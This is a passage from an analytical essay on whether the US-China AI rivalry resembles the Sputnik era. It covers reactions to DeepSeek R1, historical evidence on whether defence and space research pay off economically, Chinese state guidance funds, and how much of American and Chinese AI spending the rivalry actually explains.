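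Trump was calmer. He called the release "a wakeup call for our industries" (quoted in Steidler, *China's DeepSeek AI Coup*) but also "a positive", because American companies might now get the same results for less money. He added that nobody really knew whether the claims were true. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the news reinforced the president's decision to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). Schumer used DeepSeek to argue for new laws and Sacks used it to support scrapping old rules, much as the sponsors of the 1958 education act had used Sputnik.

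### Who was surprised?

The US government had less warning of R1's strength than the Eisenhower administration had of a Soviet satellite. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes the earlier conventional wisdom that the United States had a decisive lead because its companies could afford enormous amounts of computing power, and that export controls would protect that lead. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI had told senior officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. R1 appeared four months after the preview of o1, so that estimate was not far wrong by release dates, though officials may have imagined a larger lead when they heard it.

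Specialists had even less reason to be surprised, because DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost figure a month before the market fell, and had described the same chips and savings then. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* calls DeepSeek's technical advances overstated but treats the reaction as proof of American complacency. The timing fits this account well, since what changed in late January was largely how many people had noticed.

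### What came before the alarm, and what came after

Several of the big policy decisions that people associate with DeepSeek were made before the last week of January, which weakens the case that it changed American policy as Sputnik did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | A commission that advises Congress on China proposes a "Manhattan Project"-style programme for AI as capable as people across all cognitive tasks. |
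| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and its cost figure. |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1. Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order on AI safety. |
| 21 January 2025 | Trump announces Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others. |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days. |
| 26–27 January 2025 | Andreessen posts his comparison, and Nvidia's shares fall. |
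| July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan. |

Stargate was announced the day after R1 came out, too soon to have been arranged in response. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day of the release, and even Sacks said only that DeepSeek had confirmed a decision already made.

The AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, compares the AI contest with the space race. It recommends stricter enforcement of export controls, efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and government tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also urges American companies to release open models because they could become global standards. R1 most plausibly influenced this last recommendation, since it had just shown how quickly an open Chinese model could spread. But the president had ordered the plan three days before Andreessen's post, so DeepSeek did not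 prompt the plan, though it may have shaped the contents.

The plan's concern with China is also much older than R1. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China published its own plan to lead the field. The 2025 American plan therefore looks like a late reply to China's 2017 plan, with DeepSeek as the newest argument for it.

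China's State Council released its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025, a month after the American plan. It sets targets for spreading AI through science, industry and government, and mentions neither competition nor the United States, according to American Affairs. Its drafters may still have had the United States in mind, and the five-year plan that China approved in March 2026 refers to seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications.

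### One chip, four readings

Liu and Widder's 2026 study *AI is Discursive, AI is Material* compared discussion of DeepSeek in four sets of texts from the months after R1's release: American government documents, articles on Xinhuanet (the website of China's state news agency), and discussions on Reddit and Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site). It traced how three themes (national sovereignty, the scale of computing and openness) each tied a political story to physical things such as chips or data centres.

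Interpretations of Nvidia's H800 chip varied by source. American official texts treated it as a gap in export controls. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around the controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Xinhuanet's writers said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that controls could hold China back. Reddit users mostly discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu were pleased with DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

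The H800 is also Liu and Widder's clearest example of how claims about a race lead to policies that people then cite as proof of the race. American export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip, a Chinese laboratory did well with it, and officials took that success as a reason for more controls. Spending on data centres followed a similar pattern. Investors and officials had paid for them because they believed better AI requires ever more computing power. R1 seemed to weaken that belief, but American officials responded that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build. A policy is probably not driven by evidence if it gains support both from evidence that it is needed and from evidence that it may not be.

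Their four labels record only the dominant message in each set of texts, and people who discuss AI models on Reddit or Zhihu are not typical of either country's public. Still, other writers have noticed the same habit. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes declarations of an arms race as ways to demand money or criticise whoever is in office. Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026) quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which the defence secretary ordered the military to become "AI-first". The memorandum mentions "the AI arms race" as a settled fact in a passage on system design.

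### Was the gap really closing?

Liu and Widder say that the race "is not a fact that the commentary describes". Many analysts would answer that the commentary described a real change, because Chinese models had moved much closer to American ones. Two experts cited in Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) thought American companies were still ahead but that the gap was narrowing fast. The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock* reports that Chinese companies then released one competitive model after another.

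The evidence here is much better than it was during the missile gap, because anyone with enough computing power could download R1 and test it. OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have made the achievement less independent. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples but acknowledged that the web data used to train V3 included some AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, could not rule out copying, but told *Scientific American* that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method did not need it.

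The gap had narrowed, but R1 did not put China ahead. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before anyone else, whereas DeepSeek reproduced an ability that an American company was already selling, and made it cheap and open. Schumer himself said only that China was "catching up". Close test scores also don't establish that the two countries are in a race. Whether they are depends on what the country that finishes second would lose, and legal scholars writing in Lawfare point out that the race metaphor implies a finish line.

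When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Liu and Widder write, people in Washington and Silicon Valley again asked who was winning, as they had after every major Chinese release since R1. Chinese companies had been releasing strong models for eighteen months by then, so another one was hardly a surprise. The reaction to Kimi K3 resembles the long argument over the missile gap more than the shock of Sputnik in October 1957.

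## Does rivalry between states raise research spending, and what does the spending yield?

Rivalry can raise a government's research budget, and the United States in the 1950s and 1960s is the standard example. People who call for a new Sputnik moment usually also claim that the money was well spent and made the country richer. That claim needs separate evidence, because a frightened legislature can spend heavily on projects that benefit few people outside them, and a productive research programme can begin without a foreign enemy.

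The evidence that rivalry between states raises research spending comes mostly from timing, and it is weaker than the Sputnik story suggests. Economists have tested what the spending yields more rigorously, by comparing places, industries and firms that received more of the money with those that received less. The results vary widely between programmes.

### The federal share since 1953

The American government's research effort is usually measured by the R&D it pays for, whoever does the work, as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP). The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a federal statistical office, gives this figure for every year from 1953 to 2023 in *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). The estimate for 2024 comes from NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026).

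| Year | Federally funded R&D (% of GDP) | Business-funded R&D (% of GDP) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 0.71 | 0.58 | The Korean War ends |
| 1957 | 1.31 | 0.73 | Sputnik goes up in October |
| 1961 | 1.69 | 0.85 | Kennedy commits the country to a Moon landing |
| 1964 | 1.86 | 0.86 | Federal share peaks |
| 1979 | 1.04 | 0.99 | Late-1970s low |
| 1987 | 1.21 | 1.29 | Late Cold War high |
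| 2000 | 0.66 | 1.81 | A decade after the Cold War |
| 2017 | 0.62 | 1.97 | China publishes its AI plan |
| 2024 | 0.63 | 2.54 | Latest estimate |

The federal share rose by 1.15 percentage points between 1953 and 1964, and just over half of that rise (0.60 points) had come by 1957. Sputnik's launch came too late in 1957 to have much effect on that year's figure. However, nearly half of the rise before Sputnik came between 1955 and 1956, when business-funded R&D also jumped, so the statisticians may have changed what they counted. Excluding that year's increase, about 36 per cent of the rise came before Sputnik.

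On either calculation, the growth before the launch weakens the case that Sputnik raised spending more than the case that rivalry did, since the Cold War was well under way by 1953. But the share fell by more than 40% between 1964 and 1979, while the Soviet Union was still building missiles, so rivalry did not keep it high.

Competition with China has not raised the federal share so far. It was 0.62 per cent in 2017 and 0.63 per cent in 2024, a period that included the chip export controls and the CHIPS and Science Act. In Down To Earth's *China surpasses US in research spending*, Caroline Wagner, who studies science policy at Ohio State University, says the administration is slow to process new research proposals and wants deeper cuts, as China overtakes the United States on one measure of total R&D. A government that fears a rival can respond with trade restrictions or factory subsidies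 instead of funding research, or leave research spending to companies.

The 1964 peak is also a poor guide to how much research a country should fund. José Luis Ricón shows in Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* that much of the peak was development work on rockets, spacecraft and weapons. Excluding space and defence, federal R&D has fallen by less than half from its peak, whereas the total has fallen by about two-thirds.

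### How a rival helps a budget pass

Rivalry raises research spending most directly through military demand. According to Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the US federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture before the Second World War, and many academics feared that public money would limit their freedom. In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, the engineer Vannevar Bush and other scientists persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to fund weapons research at universities and companies.

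Prestige widens the range of projects a government can justify. In his State of the Union address in January 1958, Eisenhower described Soviet trade, arts and science as weapons in a "total cold war". If every field is part of the contest, a visible success in any of them has political value even when it has little military use. In May 1961, Kennedy set the goal of a Moon landing. NASA's budget rose from $744 million that year to $5.9 billion in 1966, or from 0.9 to 4.4 per cent of federal spending, according to a 2023 draft of Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot*.

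A foreign rival also helps win votes in a legislature, as the sponsors of the 1958 education act knew when they put "Defense" in its title. Contracts then give politicians a reason to keep a programme going. NASA's first administrator, T. Keith Glennan, hired private companies for most of the work, partly because he disliked adding to the government payroll and partly to strengthen the aerospace industry. Contractors' employment on NASA work grew from 30,500 people in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965. As a result, many members of Congress also had jobs at home to protect.

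The three main studies of what the spending achieved take the budgets as given, and none tests whether rivalry raised them.

### Wartime contracts and later inventions

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by Vannevar Bush, signed more than 2,200 contracts between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. The contracted work contributed to radar, mass-produced penicillin and the early development of the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, nearly one in eight American patents came from federally funded work, about twice the Cold War peak.

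Gross and Sampat transcribed the contracts from archives and matched the resulting inventions to patent records. They grouped patents into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD funding, and tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970.

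Before 1940, patenting in the clusters that would later get a lot of OSRD money was growing no faster than in the others. It surged during the war and fell back when the war ended, but by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents. The extreme case is Middlesex County, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed the main radar laboratory. Communications patenting there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, returned to its prewar level, and by 1965 was more than ten times that level.

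The lead lasted although OSRD closed soon after the war. Gross and Sampat found that neither the wartime contractors themselves nor further federal money in the same places accounted for it. New companies and inventors had moved in, and they drew on one another's skills and ideas.

The similar growth before 1940 counts against the possibility that officials may have backed fields that were about to boom anyway. So does OSRD's practice of choosing projects that might help win the war soon. It put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rocketry, for example, because rockets looked like weapons for a later war.

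It is harder to tell whether the country as a whole gained, because one county can grow by attracting engineers from another. Gross and Sampat therefore compared American patenting with British and French patenting in the same fields. In the fields with the most OSRD money, American patenting grew over 50 per cent more after the war. The comparison accounts for a general slump in Britain or France, but not for a setback that hit only their electronics industries. Patent counts also don't measure how useful each invention was. Gross and Sampat hesitate to apply the result to the present, when research is far larger and more international than in 1940.

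### The Moon programme and local industry

Kantor and Whalley faced a similar problem in studying the space race. NASA wanted to reach the Moon quickly, so it hired firms that were already good at the work, and those firms might have grown anyway. To separate NASA's effect from that growth, they used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to list what a space programme needed, independently of NASA's choices. They searched American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies to identify which industries in which counties had relevant skills before the race began. They compared those industries with others in large urban counties between 1947 and 1992.

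Kantor says in the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that favoured industries expanded by 35 to 50 per cent relative to the others. But other industries in the same counties did not gain, nor did neighbouring counties. Firms in the favoured industries hired more people and produced more, but they did not become noticeably more productive, even by the early 1990s.

*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), in its published version, calls the economic effects of space spending "only modest". A dollar of space spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works.

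That figure is four fifths lower than the one in the 2023 draft, so it deserves some caution. In the draft, Kantor and Whalley put the gain at $1.60 for each dollar, about the same as for other government spending. Gross and Sampat cite a 2022 version of the paper as evidence of faster productivity growth. The failure to find local technological spillovers is more secure, since it appears in both the 2023 draft and the published article. But the study covers only manufacturing, and it leaves out NASA's spending at universities and its own centres, as well as any benefits in other sectors or abroad.

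Radar research seeded new industries, while the Moon programme apparently did not. Kantor argues that the space race "cobbled together ideas that were already existing", whereas basic science creates new knowledge. But most OSRD work was applied research too, so this cannot fully explain the difference. A more likely reason is that more people could use the results of radar research. Electronics had a vast civilian market after 1945, while Moon rockets had few customers. The contrast may also be smaller than it looks, because one study measures patents and the other measures factory output.

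### Does public money replace private money?

Government R&D can crowd out private R&D, meaning companies spend less of their own money than they otherwise would. A firm may use a grant for a project it had already planned, or public projects may hire away the scientists it needs. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money pays for laboratories and know-how that make further private research worthwhile. Older studies reached different conclusions about which effect occurs. *Socioeconomic driving forces of scientific research* (2018) cites a 2000 survey in which about a third of the studies found that public money had replaced private money.

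*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) examines the question with data on industries in rich OECD countries and on firms in France. Governments may give research money to industries that are already thriving, or to ones in trouble, so a simple comparison would mislead. The paper therefore predicts each industry's defence R&D from the national total and the industry's usual share of it. When a country rearms, for example, aerospace gets more research money for reasons that have little to do with how its aerospace firms are doing.

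Researchers found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded R&D in an industry or firm raised private R&D there by 5 to 6 per cent.

For example, in an imaginary industry that adds $100 billion a year to the economy, the government funds $1 billion of the R&D and companies fund $3 billion.

1. The government raises its funding by 10 per cent, or $100 million.
2. Companies respond by raising theirs by 5 to 6 per cent, or $150 million to $180 million.
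3. Total R&D in the industry rises by $250 million to $280 million a year.
4. The extra public money equals 0.1 per cent of the industry's output. A 2019 draft of the study estimated that defence R&D worth a full 1 per cent of output would lift annual productivity growth by about a twentieth, for example from 1 per cent to 1.05 per cent. A tenth of that effect takes growth from 1 per cent to 1.005 per cent.
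5. After one year the industry produces about $5 million more than it would have done. If the higher spending continues for ten years, the gain reaches roughly $50 million a year.

The private response looks large here because companies started out spending three times as much on R&D as the government did. If they had started with $1 billion, they would have added only $50 million to $60 million. In either case the productivity gain is small compared with the research spending, though the calculation leaves out benefits to other industries and to national defence.

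Moretti and colleagues also found that public R&D in one country raised private R&D in the same industry abroad, so a government that spends to get ahead may help its foreign competitors. Their method assumes that rearmament affects companies' research only through research funding, not through the weapons orders that usually come with it. The OECD countries they studied were mostly allies of the United States, so the result may not apply to China or the Soviet Union.

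### Defence research and the whole economy

Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that studies of single programmes may not represent government research in general. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tried to avoid this problem in *The Returns to Government R&D* by studying the whole American economy. They classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five large federal agencies by the reasons behind it, and tracked national productivity afterwards.

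The December 2025 version of the paper estimates a return of 140 to 210 per cent on nondefence R&D. Read literally, an extra dollar in the country's stock of such research raises output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year. The researchers found no significant effect of defence R&D on productivity, according to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2024). They say this is because the military is often slow to release its results to the public.

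This seems to conflict with the productivity gains that Moretti and colleagues found from defence research, but both results could hold. An industry that receives defence money may become more productive partly by hiring researchers who would otherwise work in other industries, which would make the national gain smaller than the industry's. A national study also tracks one economy instead of comparing hundreds of industries, so it can easily miss a modest effect.

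The high national return on nondefence research is also in tension with Kantor and Whalley's Moon study, because federal budgets count NASA as nondefence. That return is an average over health, energy, basic science and space, so it doesn't show that a Moon programme yields as much as medical research, and it includes benefits outside manufacturing that Kantor and Whalley could not measure.

A government under pressure from a rival usually finds defence research the easiest kind to fund, but it is also the kind with the weakest evidence of a national economic return. Security may still justify the cost, but that argument is separate from the claim that the research will bring growth.

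### Where a race wastes money

Rivals duplicate each other's work because neither will share its results. The Soviet Union ran its own secret programme to land people on the Moon, and its N1 rocket failed in all four test launches between 1969 and 1972. Some duplication is useful, since two teams may try different designs and one may succeed where the other fails. But when the teams belong to hostile states, the losing side often keeps what it learned secret too.

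*The Economics of War* (2026) puts this trade-off into a simple growth model. If m is military spending as a share of the economy, productivity gains from defence research in proportion to m, at a rate φ, and loses in proportion to m², at a rate χ, through secrecy, misallocated talent and overspecialisation. Productivity is then highest when

m = φ ÷ 2χ

and falls if military spending goes beyond that point. The losses are an assumption of the model, so it cannot prove that they occur. It does explain how a small defence programme could help an economy and a very large one harm it.

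Another risk of prestige projects is that leaders may choose a goal for how it looks abroad rather than for what else it might produce. Whalley advises judging such a project by how much people value the mission itself. By that test, Apollo was worthwhile if Americans thought reaching the Moon first justified the price, even if the local return was small. The small return does weaken politicians' promises that the next moonshot will pay for itself.

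Research can shrink in fields unrelated to the rivalry even while it grows overall. *The Green Peace Dividend* (2024) uses data from many countries to study the effects of an unexpected rise in military spending of one percentage point of GDP. Total patents rose by more than 20 per cent, but patents for technologies that limit climate change or help people adapt to it fell by 10 per cent for about a year. One possible reason is that military and green research have little in common. In a smaller sample of NATO members, the rise in military spending may have reduced total patents, so the overall increase is less certain than the shift between fields.

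### The Soviet Union's return

The Soviet Union is the clearest case of a country that competed hard without gaining in proportion. It put the first satellite and the first person into orbit and eventually built a nuclear force to match the American one, as its missile numbers for 1972 show. By most Western estimates, its military took a much larger share of national output than America's. Yet Soviet economic growth slowed from the 1960s and had almost stopped by the mid-1980s.

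Some of the research money had lasting local effects. The Soviet government built "Science Cities" for military and space research, and Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022, cited by Gross and Sampat) found that these places now have more patents, better-educated residents and higher incomes than comparable places. These local gains resemble those in the American wartime clusters, even though the Soviet economy failed. Comparing places within a country can therefore reveal a large and lasting benefit without showing that the country as a whole got good value.

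Conditions outside the laboratories probably explain much of the difference. The American clusters kept growing because new companies moved in and sold wartime technologies to civilian customers. A Soviet engineer could not leave a military institute to found a company, and factory managers had little reason to risk missing their output targets by trying a new method. The comparison does not show how much the arms race itself slowed Soviet growth, because central planning would probably have slowed it even without foreign rivals.

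## How much of the money going into AI comes from the rivalry?

In 1964, near the height of the space race, the American government paid for more than twice as much R&D as American companies did. Nearly all the American money going into AI now comes from companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Federal contracts and grants for AI came to about $20.4 billion over the twelve years to 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's government plays a larger part in funding AI, though Chinese technology companies have also begun to spend heavily.

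Company accounts show who paid for a data centre but not why. A company can build one to serve customers, keep up with a competitor and please a government worried about a foreign rival, all at the same time. Researchers can separate these motives more easily by tracing public money to the firms that receive it and by checking whether private spending rises and falls with tension between the US and China.

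### From Beijing's plan to provincial funds

China's 2017 AI plan set goals but left most of the spending to others. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work and directed money to research and applications. Provinces and cities then wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies to attract companies and talented people. Each wanted to become a national centre for AI, so their immediate rivals were other Chinese provinces and cities. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* estimates that 80 per cent of the competition for Chinese industrial subsidies is local.

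In China, much of the money flows through government guidance funds, which invest public money in favoured industries, often alongside private investors. A government agency usually runs the fund and can veto its investments. The capital comes from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and state banks. China began building this system in 2005, and officials set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018. Singer and Sheehan conclude that China's 2017 AI plan redirected an existing system towards AI.

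In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced where the money went. Because 73 per cent of it passed through other funds before reaching a company, they followed shareholdings through as many as four layers. They found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital by mid-2023. About $184 billion of that had reached 9,623 AI firms.

Their definition of an AI firm covers any company whose registered business description contains a term such as "machine learning", "big data", "robotics" or "automation", and 1.4 million Chinese companies qualify. A supplier of factory machinery may therefore count as an AI firm, so the $184 billion probably overstates what the state invested in AI as most people understand it.

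State funds put 23 per cent of their money into AI firms, and private venture funds put in 21 per cent of theirs. The gap would probably be wider if a wish to overtake the United States had pushed state funds into AI against their commercial judgement. However, private investors may have favoured AI partly because the government had announced that it would favour it.

Private and state funds chose different companies. Private funds clustered in the rich coastal regions, while state funds also invested in poorer inland provinces. Privately backed firms had already produced three times as much software as state-backed ones. By the end of 2023, the state-backed firms had increased their software output by about 500 per cent, growing faster than the privately backed firms, though from a lower base.

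About 4,115 AI firms received both state and private investment, and the state invested first in about 71 per cent of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a state fund had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues infer that investors value the government's choice as a signal, perhaps because it shows which companies suit official policy. But the study cannot rule out that the state picked firms that private investors would soon have backed anyway. It also doesn't establish whether the returns justified the cost. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* mentions widespread corruption and waste in the state semiconductor funds that preceded China's national AI fund, although it defends the government's newer approach.

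The Chinese state also supports AI firms by buying from them. Beraja and colleagues estimate that it buys $5.6 billion of AI a year, and cite their earlier research showing that government orders for facial recognition stimulated innovation. A government that wants to watch its own population has reason to buy facial recognition whether or not it has a foreign rival.

### The funding surge of 2017

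Chinese companies received 11 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48 per cent in 2017, when the American share was 38 per cent, according to Singer and Sheehan. This rise may not show that AlphaGo shocked China into action, because more than half of 2017 had passed before the government's plan appeared. The total also includes private and foreign investors, and a few very large deals can change one year's share a lot.

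The surge did not last, and in 2025 Chinese companies attracted less than 4 per cent of global private investment in AI, according to Stanford HAI. The two percentages come from different databases, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but different methods are unlikely to explain all of it. Private investors turned away from Chinese AI while the rivalry with the United States intensified.

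State support has continued. China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. It also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American-led export controls, especially in semiconductors, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026). A new $138 billion national venture fund will invest in AI and other advanced technologies.

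Lee Shih Ta writes in *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that officials were also reportedly considering a network of AI data centres costing about 2 trillion yuan over five years. That would be roughly $60 billion a year, about as much as China's large technology companies invested in buildings and equipment of all kinds in 2025. The proposal was still unfinished, so it does not yet count as spending.

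### American public money and the race argument

In the United States, private investors put 14 times as much money into AI companies in 2025 alone as the federal government had awarded in AI contracts and grants over twelve years. Federal spending has been rising, but it is still far too small to explain the AI boom directly. Lee Shih Ta cites a Brookings Institution count of about $7.2 billion in funding for federal AI contracts up to March 2026.

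Politicians and companies use the race argument mainly to make private spending easier. The 2025 AI Action Plan calls for a larger electricity grid and faster permits for data centres and power plants. Faster permits cost the Treasury little but can bring forward billions of dollars of private construction. The comparison with China helps the companies' case most on energy, which Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, calls the input to AI in which the United States is least competitive (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*).

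Defence contracts bring AI companies prestige and a demanding customer, but so far little money by the industry's standards. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is slightly less than Amazon spent per day on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies also use the rivalry in lobbying. In its March 2025 proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI told the White House that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted material and American developers could not. OpenAI had a large commercial interest in being allowed to train on that material, whatever China did.

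The rivalry could also make AI companies seem less risky to investors. Those who believe Washington would never let a leading AI company fail during a race with China may lend more, or on easier terms. In 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, caused a controversy by suggesting that a federal "backstop" might help finance the company's computing infrastructure. Any effect of the rivalry on lending would not appear in public spending figures, and its size is unknown.

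### Why 23 to 1 is the wrong ratio

In the most quoted comparison of AI spending, from the AI Index, private investment in 2025 was $285.88 billion in the United States and $12.41 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Stanford HAI took the figures from the data company Quid, which counts venture capital, private equity and similar financing for AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million since 2013. A few very large deals dominate the American total. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round alone equals 14 per cent of it.

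Stanford HAI warns that this measure omits government guidance funds and so probably understates Chinese investment. If all $184 billion of state-fund investment in AI firms came between 2015, when it began to grow steadily, and mid-2023, the funds invested about $22 billion a year. Adding the same amount for 2025 as a rough correction would raise the Chinese total to about $34 billion and lower the ratio of US to Chinese investment to about 8 to 1. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the definition of an AI firm is broad and nobody has yet traced the later investments in the same way.

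The measure also leaves out what is now the largest part of the money, the capital spending that established companies fund from their own profits on data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment. In the third quarter of 2026 the four American companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts their expected total for the year at nearly three times the level of two years ago.

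Chinese companies spend less, but their spending is growing fast. In the same quarter, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, up 60 per cent, according to *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界. Their combined spending was about $20 billion. Tencent's figure may have been unusually high because the company was also paying in advance for computing power. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and another large buyer of chips, is privately held and does not publish comparable accounts.

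| What the figures measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Private investment in AI companies, 2013–2025 | $757.3 billion | $131.8 billion | 6 to 1 |
| Capital spending by major technology companies, 2026 estimate | $791 billion | $118 billion | 7 to 1 |
| Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion (four companies) | About $20 billion (two companies) | About 11 to 1 |
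| Public money | $20.4 billion in contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $184 billion invested by state funds, 2000–2023 | Not comparable |

The 2026 estimates, which Lee Shih Ta cites from the investment firm Capital Group, are probably the fairest single comparison of current spending, but even they include things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for about 65 per cent of the company's capital spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest supports its shops and deliveries.

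### Would companies have spent the money without a rival?

Executives justify this spending to investors by talking about customers and profit. In late 2025 Amazon's finance chief called AI "a massive opportunity with the potential for strong returns", CFO Dive reported. A year later Amazon's managers forecast that cloud revenue would grow by more than 40 per cent a year in 2027 and 2028. Alibaba attributed its higher spending to customer demand and more expensive chip components, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

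Such statements are weak evidence on their own, because executives must give shareholders a commercial reason and have an incentive to give politicians a patriotic one. But customers do seem to want the capacity. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reports that demand for AI computing still exceeded supply at Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Microsoft, although analysts could not yet link the investment to clear returns.

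Companies can also spend because they fear losing to each other, even without pressure from a foreign state. A cloud provider that runs out of capacity may lose customers to another American provider long before it loses any to a Chinese one. By late 2026, quarterly free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Spending on that scale could reflect a race, but these companies compete mainly with each other.

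The timing of investment also suggests that rivalry between states was not its main cause. Worldwide corporate investment in AI, including mergers and share offerings, fell from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201 billion in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. The US imposed its main chip controls on China midway through this decline. Higher interest rates and lower share prices affected investors more than the growing hostility between the two governments did.

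Investment then more than doubled in 2025. Revenue at the leading American AI companies was growing extremely fast that year, which gave investors an ordinary reason to put in more. The year also began with the alarm over DeepSeek, and someone who thinks the rivalry matters more could point to that timing. But DeepSeek's low costs initially seemed to be a reason to spend less, as the fall in Nvidia's shares showed.

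Private investment in China also suggests that national competition is not enough to attract investors, even as the contest intensifies. British AI companies raised nearly half as much private money as Chinese ones in 2025, though Britain's economy is about a fifth the size of China's. Lee Shih Ta attributes China's weak private investment to poor commercial prospects. American cloud companies sell computing power and software around the world, whereas China's big cloud companies earn 90 to 95 per cent of their revenue at home, and fierce price competition has made it hard to profit from language models.

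Rivalry can also reduce investment. In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the company might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its overall investment plans because rules on computing power were changing around the world (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). He expected the new export controls to affect Alibaba's products and services in 2027. Alibaba still had commercial reasons to build, since Wu had also said that investments in AI computing should pay for themselves within three years.

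China's semiconductor programme is the clearest case of spending caused by the rivalry. Chan says American restrictions on Huawei, and later on AI chips, made Chinese policymakers treat self-sufficiency as a priority across the whole supply chain. Without them, China would have little reason to reproduce so much equipment that it could buy abroad. Even here, the rivalry sped up an older policy, since China had founded its two largest chip manufacturers by 2000 and in 2014 set out plans to lead the industry.

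The rivalry also explains some of China's response to ChatGPT, which was released in late 2022. After seeing the chatbot, Chinese leaders concluded that their country had fallen behind, and they made closing the gap a priority. But economic growth had dropped to about 3 per cent that year, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, so the government badly needed a new source of growth regardless of the rivalry.

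On this evidence, American companies would probably have spent most of this money without the rivalry with China, though perhaps more slowly and with less help getting permits and electricity. The rivalry explains a larger share of Chinese spending, especially on chips. Neither share can be expressed as a percentage, because no comparable country has developed AI on this scale without a rival.

### One race or several?

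How much the rivalry matters also depends on what the two countries are competing for. Many Americans describe a single contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. On this view, computing power, or compute, matters most. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Time magazine that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress".

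The case for a single race is strongest if AI can speed up research on AI. A country with slightly better systems could then use them to build the next generation sooner, and a lead of a few months might grow until a rival could not close it. Coming second would be a serious loss, so it could make sense to spend enormous sums before making any profit. But if followers can keep catching up, the same lead is worth much less.

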